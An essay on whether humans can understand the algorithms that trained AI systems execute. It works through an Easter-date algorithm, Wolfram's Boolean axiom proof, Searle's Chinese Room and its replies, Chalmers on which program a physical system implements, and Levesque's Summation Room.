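# Whether humans can understand the algorithms that artificial reasoners execute

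## What it would mean to understand a reasoner's algorithm

An artificial reasoner is a built system that reaches conclusions or solves problems by computation, such as a chess program, a theorem prover or a language model that works through mathematical questions. For decades people wrote the procedures these systems followed, but the most capable ones now come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a system's internal settings until the results are good. The makers of such a system can run it, copy it and read every number inside it without being able to explain how it reaches its answers. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers disagree about whether that ignorance is temporary. One argument is that these machines may run procedures that no human can grasp as a whole.

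Even a calculation that fits on a sheet of paper shows what it takes to "grasp as a whole". The twelve lines below find the date of Easter Sunday in the Gregorian calendar.

| Line | Instruction | For 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = remainder of year ÷ 19 | 12 |
| 2 | b = whole part of year ÷ 100 | 20 |
| 3 | c = remainder of year ÷ 100 | 26 |
| 4 | d = whole part of b ÷ 4; e = remainder | 5; 0 |
| 5 | f = whole part of (b + 8) ÷ 25 | 1 |
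| 6 | g = whole part of (b − f + 1) ÷ 3 | 6 |
| 7 | h = remainder of (19a + b − d − g + 15) ÷ 30 | 12 |
| 8 | i = whole part of c ÷ 4; k = remainder | 6; 2 |
| 9 | p = remainder of (32 + 2e + 2i − h − k) ÷ 7 | 2 |
| 10 | m = whole part of (a + 11h + 22p) ÷ 451 | 0 |
| 11 | n = h + p − 7m + 114 | 128 |
| 12 | month = whole part of n ÷ 31; day = remainder + 1 | 4; 5 |

The answer is 5 April, the date of Easter in 2026. Anyone who can divide can check each line, but few who do will see why the lines together give the right Sunday, or why the number 451 appears in them. For these readers the recipe has local intelligibility, meaning that they can follow each step, but it lacks global intelligibility, which requires understanding how the steps together produce the result well enough to explain why it is right or wrong on new cases.

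The words about new cases matter most. If someone deleted line 10 and set m to 0, the procedure would still give the right date for every Easter from 1982 to 2048, so testing it on those sixty-seven years would not reveal the error. For 2049 it would give 25 April, a week late. Predicting that error requires knowing what the lines are for. Easter is the Sunday after the full moon that the church's tables place on or after 21 March. The moon's phases return to nearly the same dates every 19 years, which is the reason for line 1; h is the number of days from 21 March to the full moon, and p + 1 is the number of days from the full moon to the next Sunday. In some years the tables move a full moon at the end of its range one day earlier. This changes the date of Easter only if the full moon was on a Sunday, in which case Easter comes a week earlier, and line 10 identifies exactly those years.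 Explaining a procedure means giving an account like this one, which is true, shorter than the full list of steps, and about how the procedure produces its result.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, observes that mathematicians often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who thought that most readers also want to know why the steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another". One of Avigad's examples is the fact that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1², 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof uses school algebra to multiply out (a² + b²)(c² + d²), subtract and add 2abcd, and regroup the terms as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Every step is valid, but the reader still wonders where 2abcd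 came from. A different proof treats a² + b² as the norm of the complex number a + bi, where the norm is a + bi multiplied by a − bi. This proof removes the mystery because the norm of a product equals the product of the norms.

Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, hold that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its underlying plan. This definition fits the Easter recipe, whose author had a plan. It fits a machine's procedure less well, because there may never have been a plan to reconstruct. A definition that covers both cases can require only a grasp of how the steps produce the result. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, describes a "mesoscopic" kind of surveyability, between following single steps and grasping the whole, in which the reader takes in elementary steps as a group. Much of what people call understanding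 a long procedure is probably partial in this way.

The gap between checking and understanding is much wider for a proof that the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram obtained in January 2000. It establishes that a single axiom, ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c, is enough to generate all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The dot can stand for "not both". An automated theorem prover found the proof. Each step inserts an axiom or an earlier result by pattern matching, according to the Wolfram Data Repository's *Proof of Wolfram's Axiom for Boolean Algebra*. In *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, Wolfram (2018) wrote, "it's straightforward to verify each step. But why is the result true?"

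Wolfram returned to the question in January 2025 in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*. The proof has 307 steps, and he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had made much progress in understanding it in a quarter of a century. Reaching the intermediate result a·b = b·a takes 104 steps, or 83,314 using only the original axiom. He looked for a better notation and for landmarks in the proof, but of the results that most of the proof relies on, he recognised only a·b = b·a as already known to mathematicians.

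### Written algorithms and learned ones

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an output, such as the twelve Easter lines. A neural network also carries out an algorithm, though it looks very different on the page. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) describes the network as layers of units called neurons. Each neuron turns many incoming numbers into one outgoing number and passes it to the next layer. Numbers called weights set how much each input counts. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 5 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1, and then typically applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero.

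A training program sets the network's weights, so nobody chooses them individually. The program repeatedly feeds in examples for which people already have the right answers, compares the network's output with those answers, and shifts the weights slightly to bring the output closer. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, has more than 60 million weights, though a person could check any single multiplication in it by hand.

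The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A machine that finds the date of Easter, for example, computes the Sunday after a certain full moon. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and representations the machine uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical material that carries out the procedure, such as pencil and paper or a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply these levels to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that people have essentially complete formal knowledge of the implementation level, which amounts to multiplying matrices of weights on known hardware, but lack an account of the computational and algorithmic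 levels.

Different procedures can do the same job. A printed list of Easter dates gives the same answers as the twelve lines for every year it covers, but it is a lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible input and computes nothing. Someone who explained the twelve lines as a table lookup would get every date right but be wrong about how the recipe works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that merely gives the same outputs as a network from one whose stages match the network's internal stages. An explanation must match those stages to be faithful in the sense that matters here.

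### Writing, executing, predicting, explaining

People usually expect a programmer who "knows" a program to be able to write it, execute it by hand, predict its output and explain it. A person can have any one of these abilities without the other three.

Executing an algorithm, predicting its output, writing it and explaining it are separate abilities. A pupil who works through the twelve lines executes them, but she did not write them, did not know the date beforehand, and cannot say what h stands for. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols, starts from a similar case. A churchwarden with a printed table can predict the result for 2049 without doing any arithmetic. A programmer who tries different numbers in line 10 until a batch of known dates comes out right has written a working line, but he left the executing to his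 computer, cannot predict the date for a year outside the batch, and does not know why 451 works. A teacher can explain why long multiplication works for numbers of any length, though she did not invent the method and cannot give the product of two fifty-digit numbers until somebody works it out.

### The argument

The case for thinking that artificial reasoners may be beyond human understanding runs as follows.

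1. People can build a reasoner without anyone writing its procedure.
2. Training selects procedures for their results, and not for their fit with concepts that people have.
3. Human beings have limited memory, limited time and a limited stock of concepts.
4. So the procedure that a trained reasoner executes may not be globally intelligible to them.

The first premise is the least disputed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", and no human designed how such a system should do its task. Constructing a reasoner therefore includes training it as well as writing it.

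A 1996 experiment recounted in Nautilus illustrates both this and the premise about selection. Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software design a circuit to tell two audio tones apart, using techniques similar to those that train networks today. After thousands of rounds of rearranging components, the software found a layout that worked almost perfectly. It used fewer parts than a human engineer would have, and several of them had no physical connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. Thompson took it apart and found that it relied on slight electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components, which engineers normally guard against. The same layout failed on another batch of components, and the original failed when the room temperature changed. The software had selected layouts only for giving correct answers. Thompson did work out how the circuit functioned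 after several experiments, so it is an example of a procedure that nobody wrote and nobody understood at first, which is less than the conclusion claims.

Peter Hankins, who blogs about consciousness and the philosophy of mind at Conscious Entities, wrote in 2016 that a learned system has no set of instructions to examine, and that its way of deciding may exceed "in brute complexity" what people can understand, even when they have all the details. By 2019 he had gone further, suggesting in *Explaining to humans* that deep learning systems are likely to use methods which, "though sound, are in principle incomprehensible to human beings". He means that these methods work for a reason, rather than by luck, but that people cannot grasp the reason. He worries that people who do not understand why a method works cannot be sure that it will not suddenly fail.

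### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Not globally intelligible to people" can mean at least three things:

- Nobody understands the procedure now.
- No unaided person could understand it.
- No community of people could understand it, whatever tools they had and however long they took.

Hankins's remark about brute complexity fits the claim about an unaided person, since a thousand people with computers might understand something too complex for one person alone. His phrase "in principle" sounds more like the claim about any community, though by "human beings" he could mean individuals or groups.

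Philosophers of science have drawn a similar line for computer simulations, using terms from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know at t all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether one is justified in accepting the result. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, explains that plain opacity depends on what the agent happens to know and can disappear as the agent learns, while essential opacity depends on the agent's capacities. He adds that both come in degrees.

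The claim that nobody understands a procedure now means, roughly, that the procedure is currently opaque to everyone. The two bolder claims both concern essential opacity, but in one X is a person with a pencil, and in the other X is a whole research community with its instruments. Humphreys also considers groups, writing that the speed and complexity of the computations in most simulations put them beyond what any "group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand". "In practice" is weaker than the "impossible" of his definition, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

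His terms also do not match global intelligibility exactly, because they concern knowing the elements of a process. Anyone can look up every element of Wolfram's proof without understanding the proof as a whole, whereas the teacher of long multiplication understands a calculation without having seen any of its lines.

### What evidence would bear on each

The claim that nobody understands a given system now is about the state of research, and one good explanation would refute it. That explanation would have to match the steps the system takes and let people predict where it will go wrong. A long failure to find one supports the claim only in proportion to how many people tried and how hard. Twenty-five years without progress on Wolfram's proof would be stronger evidence if hundreds of mathematicians had worked on it.

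Whether an unaided person can understand a system depends on the length of the shortest true account of it in terms that a person can learn. Reading out AlexNet's 60 million weights at one per second would take nearly two years without sleep, and nobody would remember them at the end. But this rules out only understanding by reading the whole list, and a system with that many weights might still have a short account. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. People understand a body of observations when they have a more concise description from which they could reproduce it or predict further cases. Not just any compression will do, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. If able people repeatedly failed to master the best available account of a system after good teaching, that would be evidence that an unaided person cannot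 understand it. A single person who could carry the account in her head and apply it to new cases would show that it is possible.

Failed attempts to understand an algorithm can never show that no community could understand it. Humphreys grants, in reply to critics, that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a simulation can now handle, the opacity in applying the model would disappear, and nobody can predict what new mathematics will be found. Support for the claim would have to be stronger, such as a mathematical proof that a program has no account short enough for people to use, or the discovery of an "alien concept", one that matters to a machine's computation and that people cannot grasp. Researchers have recovered the algorithms of some networks, and each such case refutes the claim for that network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the opposite view as a general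 conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms learned by neural networks that generalise to new cases. They do not claim to have proved it, but argue that research to recover these algorithms is hopeless unless the conjecture is true.

Hankins noticed a complication with using tools to understand a reasoner. If the tool is itself a learned system, its workings are as obscure as those of the systems it explains, and it could fail suddenly despite a good record. If people write the tool by hand instead, they seem to need the understanding it was meant to supply. Hankins thinks such tools can at least expose systems that rely on the wrong features of their data, because people can often recognise a bad reason even where they could not follow a good one. But a machine's explanation would count as evidence that a community understands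 a reasoner only if people could check it against the reasoner's own steps.

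## The man in the Chinese Room and the program he follows

In the best-known thought experiment about machine understanding, a man executes a program by hand with no idea what it is for. The American philosopher John Searle devised it to argue against strong AI, his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, did not object to weak AI, the more modest view that computers are useful for testing ideas about the mind.

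### Stories about a hamburger

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. People can often answer such questions even when the story leaves the answer out. If a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, most people will say he did not eat it. If he is delighted with it and leaves a large tip, they will say he did. Schank's program could give the same answers because his team had given it a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

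Searle imagines himself in a locked room doing this program's work. He knows no Chinese, so Chinese characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which characters to hand back in response to which shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call his responses answers and the English rules the program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the people outside write them so well, that no reader could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

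The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, yet he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. He has everything that a program could give a computer, so Searle concludes that a computer running the program understands nothing either. The argument does not depend on the details of Schank's program, because a person could follow the rules of any other program with just as little understanding. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do, but he denies that executing a program is ever enough by itself to make a machine think.

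Three invented rules, much simpler than anything Schank's group wrote, show what the man has and what he lacks.

| What the man reads | What a programmer could add |
|---|---|
| If 焦 appears in the second batch, mark box 1. | 焦 means "burnt". A mark in box 1 records spoiled food. |
| If 怒 appears in the second batch, mark box 2. | 怒 means "angry". A mark in box 2 records an unhappy customer. |
| If 吃 appears in the third batch and both boxes have marks, hand back 没有. | 吃 means "eat". An unhappy customer with spoiled food probably did not eat it, so the answer is "he didn't". |

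The left column is enough to execute the program flawlessly. The right column also lets a reader predict mistakes. Suppose a diner happily eats burnt toast and then gets angry about the bill. The rules will produce 没有, which is wrong, and the man will hand it over just as he would a right answer. A programmer can see that the mistake happens because the rules treat the food as the cause of the anger.

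### A mill, a chess game and a stadium

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a similar, earlier thought experiment from Gottfried Leibniz's *Monadology*. Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, and is so large that they could walk into it as into a mill. Inside they would find only parts pushing against one another, and "never anything by which to explain a perception". He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, not a machine.

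The visitor to Leibniz's machine can see every part at work, much as the man in the room can read every rule. A visitor who finds no perception among the parts may still learn a good deal about how the machine works. A miller walking through a real mill can work out how it grinds corn and why damp grain jams it. Someone inside Leibniz's machine might likewise discover how it does sums, and why it gets some of them wrong, without being able to say whether it feels anything.

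One later forerunner of the room, closer to computing, is the "paper machine" that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1948, a list of simple instructions in ordinary language for a person to carry out. Turing wrote one that played chess, so he knew what game the instructions played and that their symbols stood for moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person carrying them out need not know the game, or even that symbols such as N–QB7 are moves.

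In *The Game*, a 1961 story that Anatoly Mickevich published under the name A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. Each student does a small calculation on the numbers he receives. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. They now know what the calculation achieved, which is part of what David Marr called the computational level, but not how their ones and zeros produced a translation. A student who wanted to know that would need the organisers' plan.

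### Three questions about one room

It is easy to run together three questions about Searle's room:

- Does the man understand Chinese?
- Does the whole system, meaning the man together with his rulebook and papers, understand Chinese?
- Could anyone understand the program as a whole?

Searle argues that neither the man nor the system understands Chinese. He does not address whether anyone could understand the program. When he discusses explanation, he is attacking the claim that the program explains human understanding. Asking whether artificial reasoners are beyond human grasp is something like asking the reverse, whether humans can explain the program.

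The man's ignorance does not settle whether humans can understand the program he follows. He is ignorant because he has not learned Chinese and nobody has told him what the rules are for. A language course and the programmers' notes might remedy both. In Humphreys's terms, the program is opaque to the man now, but nothing in the story makes it essentially opaque to him, let alone to everyone else.

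The programmers outside the room may understand the program perfectly well. Searle has them call one batch of symbols a story and another questions, so they at least know what the batches are, and he writes that the information in the Chinese symbols exists "solely in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters". Schank's group built their program and its database by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sentence or two it produced about restaurants could rarely surprise them once they had removed the errors. Weak AI, the use of programs to test ideas about the mind, depends on programs that researchers can understand, because they cannot learn much about a hypothesis from a program they cannot read.

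The thought experiment does not guarantee that the programmers understand what they have written. In one objection that Searle considers, a program copies, firing by firing, what a native speaker's neurons do when she reads a story in Chinese. The programmers would need an extremely detailed record of her brain, but they would not need to know why one firing rather than another leads to the right answer. Searle replaces the computer with a man who follows an English manual to open and close valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The Chinese answers come out at the far end, and Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything.

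Searle therefore reaches the same conclusion about a program that its programmers can explain line by line and one that may baffle them. His argument relies only on the fact that each is a program, so it doesn't show which programs people can explain. It applies in the same way to systems whose makers cannot explain them.

### If the room did understand Chinese

Searle may also be wrong about the room, and the system may understand Chinese stories in whatever sense a native speaker does. Even then, the rulebook would be the same, and the man would still mark box 1 when he sees 焦 without knowing why. His prediction about the angry diner would be no better than before. The system would understand hamburgers and waitresses, which is different from understanding the rulebook.

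Native speakers of any language are in a similar position. The man understands the English stories but cannot state a procedure for understanding them, and Searle sees no reason to suppose that he follows one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which parts of the brain solve tensor equations when somebody catches a cricket ball. Few cricketers could write those equations down. If Copeland's description is right, a person's brain can carry out the procedure behind a skill without the person being able to explain it.

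Passing the man a note that asks, in Chinese, how the answers are produced might not reveal how the program works. A fluent reply would show that the program can produce sentences about itself, but those sentences might not match the rules the man had just followed. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asked ChatGPT in 2024 how it understood English, the answer was "through a combination of patterns and context", which gives a reader little help in predicting the system's next mistake.

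People have also tried to reason in the other direction, from how a machine works to whether it understands. Searle imagines a robot whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a person's. He agrees that it would be rational to attribute a mind to the robot as long as nobody knew more about it, but he would stop doing so on learning that a man inside was shuffling symbols by rule. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt drew the opposite conclusion in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought it was easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a human being, because people can see exactly how the machine works.

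Unlike Searle's argument, theirs requires someone to have explained at least part of the program. Searle needs to know only that the robot runs on a formal program, which its manufacturer could tell him. He might be right that such a robot has no mind even if nobody understood its program. On his view, an adding machine also understands nothing, though a competent engineer can explain every part of it.

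### Memorising the rulebook

Many of Searle's critics grant that the man does not understand Chinese but argue that the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, roughly what the processor is in a computer. Searle calls this the systems reply. He responds that the man could memorise the rules and the stored symbols, do all the working in his head and leave the room. The man still would not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means, and Searle argues that the system could not understand anything either, because every part of it would now be inside the man.

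Whether this defeats the systems reply depends on whether a person must understand whatever any part of him understands. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) denied that he must in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that everyone would agree that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. Searle had already answered this sort of proposal by arguing that the part of the man that deals with English knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which.

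Both sides can accept that memorising a program is not enough to explain why it works. Once the man has memorised the rulebook, he has the complete text in his head, with every intermediate mark, and he still cannot say why the rules work. His lack of an explanation therefore cannot be due only to seeing one page at a time. (The example assumes that a human memory could hold a rulebook of the necessary size.) In McCarthy's version, Hyde knows every step but cannot read the answers, while Jekyll, if he exists, can read them and need not know any of the steps.

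The man might still get further, because he understands English and can reason about what he has memorised. Even without knowing Chinese, he could notice that 没有 depends on two marks together, or prove that some rule can never apply. The philosopher Tim Crane wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that if the man lived among Chinese people with the rules in his head, he would "before too long come to realize what these symbols mean".

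A dictionary might be all he needed to understand the three rules about burnt food. Once he knew the words for "burnt" and "angry", he could probably guess what the boxes were for. But suppose the rules told him to multiply each character's number by 0.37, add the result to four thousand running totals and compare the totals at the end. He could look up the meaning of the input and output in a dictionary, but not the meaning of total number 2,816. Even after learning Chinese, he could execute the program but would have no explanation of it.

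A variant called the virtual mind reply says that running the program may create a new person, distinct from both the man and the whole system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole supports it by considering how the room would answer ordinary questions. Its answers to "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" would not be about Searle. One program might even answer in Chinese and in Korean as if two people with different memories were speaking, with the Chinese speaker denying any knowledge of Korean. Neither could be the man, so his lack of understanding would not show that they lacked it too.

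On this view, facts about the man explain very little. The room's story about breakfast depends on the program and its database, and another operator who followed the rules correctly would produce the same story. An outsider might become good at predicting the conversation by treating the virtual speaker as an acquaintance with settled opinions and a dislike of noodles, without being able to explain how the rules produce that dislike. The philosopher Margaret Boden objects that Searle has his readers take the implementer's perspective, from which they miss the larger picture. Whether or not this saves the claim that something in the room understands Chinese, it seems exactly right as a description of the man's trouble with the program, because following his instructions only ever requires him to attend to the next rule.

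### Which program is a machine running?

The man's rulebook determines which program he is executing. A machine contains no English rulebook, and ten years later Searle argued that physics alone could not determine which program a machine is executing. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) starts from the standard definition of computation, which specifies symbols such as 0 and 1 and rules for changing them, but not what the symbols are made of. Engineers use voltages, but cogs or water pipes would also work, and one philosopher had described a computer made of cats, mice and cheese. Somebody therefore has to decide which physical states count as 0 and which as 1.

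If people may freely choose which physical states count as which symbols, they can find almost any program almost anywhere. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he saw a deeper problem that it would not solve. A physical state, he argued, is a symbol only for somebody who treats it as one. Similarly, people might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but an object functions as a chair only for someone who uses it that way.

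Searle held that a program is a real cause of what happens when a person consciously follows it, as the man in the room does when he reads a rule and acts on it. An electronic computer, he argued, only behaves as if it were following rules, and the people who program and use it supply the interpretation. He compared the visual system to a nail, which goes a certain distance into a board when a hammer hits it, without first computing the distance. This opposed Marr's description of vision as the execution of algorithms.

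If he is right, there may be no single correct answer to which algorithm a machine executes. With a word processor, people can at least point to the text that the programmers wrote. A trained network's weights have no such text behind them, and two researchers could attribute different algorithms to the same network without either being wrong about its physics. The claim that nobody can understand *the* algorithm would then need revising before anyone could test it.

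### Chalmers's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers thought this freedom of interpretation was largely an illusion. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) mainly answers a more detailed argument by Hilary Putnam, which considers an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity keep disturbing it. A simple program might alternate between states A and B. If we call the rock's conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its conditions during the other three "B", then the rock has gone through ABABABA, as the program requires. Putnam could do the same with other programs.

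Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only the states that happened to occur. To execute a program, a system must also be one that would have gone into the right state from any other state the program mentions. In outline, his definition requires a mapping f from the system's physical states to the program's states. Whenever the program has a rule that leads from P to Q, any physical state p with f(p) = P must cause the system to enter some state q with f(q) = Q. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because nothing would have ensured that it still went into B if a slightly different draught had blown over it at 12:03. Searle's wall almost certainly fails for the same reason.

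This condition is too easy to meet. Chalmers imagines one machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. The two always give the same output but use very different procedures. Yet if the first machine also records its inputs and has a dial with enough settings, it counts as executing the second machine's program under a suitable mapping. The problem arises because the condition treats a machine's entire state at one moment as a single item with no parts.

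Chalmers's remedy is to describe each state as a list of components, such as the squares on a tape or the cells in a grid. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program's rules require. Very few objects meet these requirements for a complex program. A fake with only three components could meet them if every component stored the whole history of all three, but it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. Chalmers admits that his account still counts such impossibly large systems as running the program. It may also exclude some real computers, because they move the contents of a component from one place in memory to another.

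In the Chinese Room, the man's brain has one causal organisation and the marks on his papers have another, and Chalmers expects a mind to go with each. The observation about the marks is useful even to someone who doesn't accept the second mind. If the man had not marked box 1, he would not have handed back 没有. Facts of this kind hold whether or not anybody reads Chinese, and a person would have to collect them to explain the program.

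It is less clear how far this answers Searle. The philosopher John Preston separates Searle's argument that everything runs every program from his more fundamental argument that syntax is relative to an observer. Chalmers's definition answers the example of the wall, and so the first argument. On the second, Chalmers says only that whether a system's causes and effects match a given program is an objective matter, whether or not computation is intrinsic to physics. Searle could accept much of this, since he places no limit in advance on the patterns that people might discover in nature, and he grants that someone who knows such a pattern can predict later stages from earlier ones. But he denies that the pattern is a computation until somebody interprets it, and he denies that it explains how the physical system works.

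The objective pattern is most of what matters for understanding a reasoner. One test of an account is whether people can use it to predict correctly what the machine would do on new cases, and what it would do if they altered one of its parts. They can't make an account pass just by choosing convenient labels, but more than one account may pass. Chalmers concedes that most physical systems execute more than one program, and that people choose among the true descriptions according to their purposes. The philosopher Oron Shagrir goes further and argues that the available theories allow a single system to execute several different complex automata at once.

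A simple circuit can have two correct descriptions. Its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high stands for "true", the circuit computes *and*. If high stands for "false", the same circuit computes *or*, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Engineers who disagree about the name will still make identical predictions about the voltages. Disagreements about larger systems may be more serious, but explanations that attribute different algorithms to a machine do not necessarily conflict.

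Chalmers's point about what a system would have done in other circumstances also bears on the man in the room. Replying to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time any open physical system goes through the trace of a program's run, meaning the sequence of states the program passes through in that run. Even if that is true, a trace is a poor guide to a procedure. The faulty Easter recipe, with m fixed at 0, leaves the same trace as the correct one for decades. The man learns a great many traces by executing the rules. He can also learn from the rulebook what he would do in cases that have not come up, but only one rule at a time, and he has to work through a new story to find out where it will lead.

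Suppose one of the programmers works in the room next door, with the same rulebook and the same Chinese batches. She makes the same marks as the man and hands back the same characters, so they execute the same program. When the story of the burnt toast arrives, both hand back 没有, but only she can say that the answer is wrong and which assumption in the rules made it wrong. Executing a program gives a person local intelligibility, since nobody can carry out a rule without understanding what to do. It need not give global intelligibility, which the programmer had before she executed the program.

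## Running an addition book and a language model by hand

Some rulebooks teach the person who follows them. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) describes one that wouldn't work for Searle's thought experiment, because anyone who memorised it would learn some Chinese. Its opening page explains in English that the marks on the paper are Chinese. The reader has to translate them using the rest of the book, think of a reply and translate it back. Levesque calls this a Type 2 book. Searle needs a Type 1 book, which a person can memorise without learning Chinese, and Levesque argues that no such book could exist. Since nobody knows what a complete rulebook for Chinese would contain, he argues from a task simple enough for him to write out the whole book.

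### Twenty numbers on a sheet of paper

Levesque's Summation Room contains a person who cannot add. People hand him twenty ten-digit numbers, and he must return their sum. His first rulebook, Book A, has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on, twenty levels deep. He turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and continues until he reaches a single entry, which he copies out. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding, just as he would not be adding if he phoned a friend for the answer.

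Book A is a lookup table with 10²⁰⁰ entries, too many for anyone to make. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. He considered a store of 10²⁰ entries the largest anyone could build at the time, and that would cover only the sums of two ten-digit numbers. If Book A were cut to 10²⁰ entries, the chance that it contained a random list of numbers would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

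Conversation tables have the same problem. The blogger SE Gyges calculates in *Building the Chinese Room* that a table of replies to every possible message of 100 Chinese characters would need about 10⁴³⁰ entries. Choi (2026) points out in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that a person can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many of these questions, so a finite book that answered them all would have to contain a general method for multiplying.

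Levesque's Book B contains one for sums, and it is no longer than a pamphlet. It consists of four procedures:

- PROC1 takes two digits and finds the entry where their row and column meet in a printed table. For 7 and 8 the entry is 15.
- PROC2 takes one digit and a three-digit number, and uses the table three times to produce a new three-digit number.
- PROC3 applies PROC2 to a column of twenty digits, one after another, starting from whatever the previous column left over.
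- PROC4 applies PROC3 to the ten columns from right to left. It keeps the last digit of each result and passes the other two on to the next column. In the leftmost column it keeps all three.

Suppose PROC2 receives the digit 7 and the number 058. The person looks up 7 with 8 and finds 15. He keeps the 5 and looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, which gives 06. He keeps the 6 and looks up the 0 with the remaining 0, which gives 00. The digits he kept, read from last to first, make 065. Readers who can add will recognise 58 + 7 = 65, with a carried one. The whole sheet takes 600 lookups, or an hour and forty minutes at ten seconds each.

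### Has he learned to add?

Levesque claims that someone who follows Book B "is literally adding the numbers", and that someone who memorises it has learned how to add. He concedes that this person may not realise it, because they may never have heard of addition and the book could use unfamiliar symbols in place of digits. Levesque compares this person to Bob, who speaks French. French is Alice's first language, so Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, though he may not know that he does.

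Book B as printed handles only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque admits that calling this "addition" is generous, but we do so because we can see how easily someone could adapt the book to longer lists. The people making that judgment already know how to add. Under Choi's stricter definition, a system knows addition only if a description of fixed length covers numbers of any size, so a circuit built for numbers of one length does not qualify. Even when a system qualifies, the knowledge Choi describes belongs to the rulebook, and the person using the rulebook may have none of it.

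One way to test Levesque's claim is to let the person adapt the book himself. Suppose he changes "twenty" to "a hundred" throughout. On some lists he will now break the book's limits on the first digit of a running total, including the rule that PROC2 applies only to numbers that do not begin with 9. With a hundred numbers he can ignore these limits and still get every sum right, since no column can total more than 999. But with a hundred and one numbers, each consisting of ten nines, he will get 909,899,899,899 instead of 1,009,999,999,899. Someone who knows that the three digits are hundreds, tens and units can see that the procedure has no place for a thousands digit, but a person who has only memorised Book B cannot tell a harmless breach from a serious one.

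This does not quite refute Levesque. Many children add correctly but cannot say why carrying works, and it would be odd to deny that they know how to add. He is probably right that the person in the room has the same skill, though it is a skill in executing the procedure rather than explaining it.

He could get further by studying the pamphlet. Even with ten strange shapes in place of the digits, he might notice that the order of the two shapes he looks up never matters, and that each row of the table repeats the row above, shifted by one place. From there a curious person could work out that the shapes have an order and that the table's entries come from counting along it. A reader can learn what Book B does by studying it because it is short and people readily recognise its patterns.

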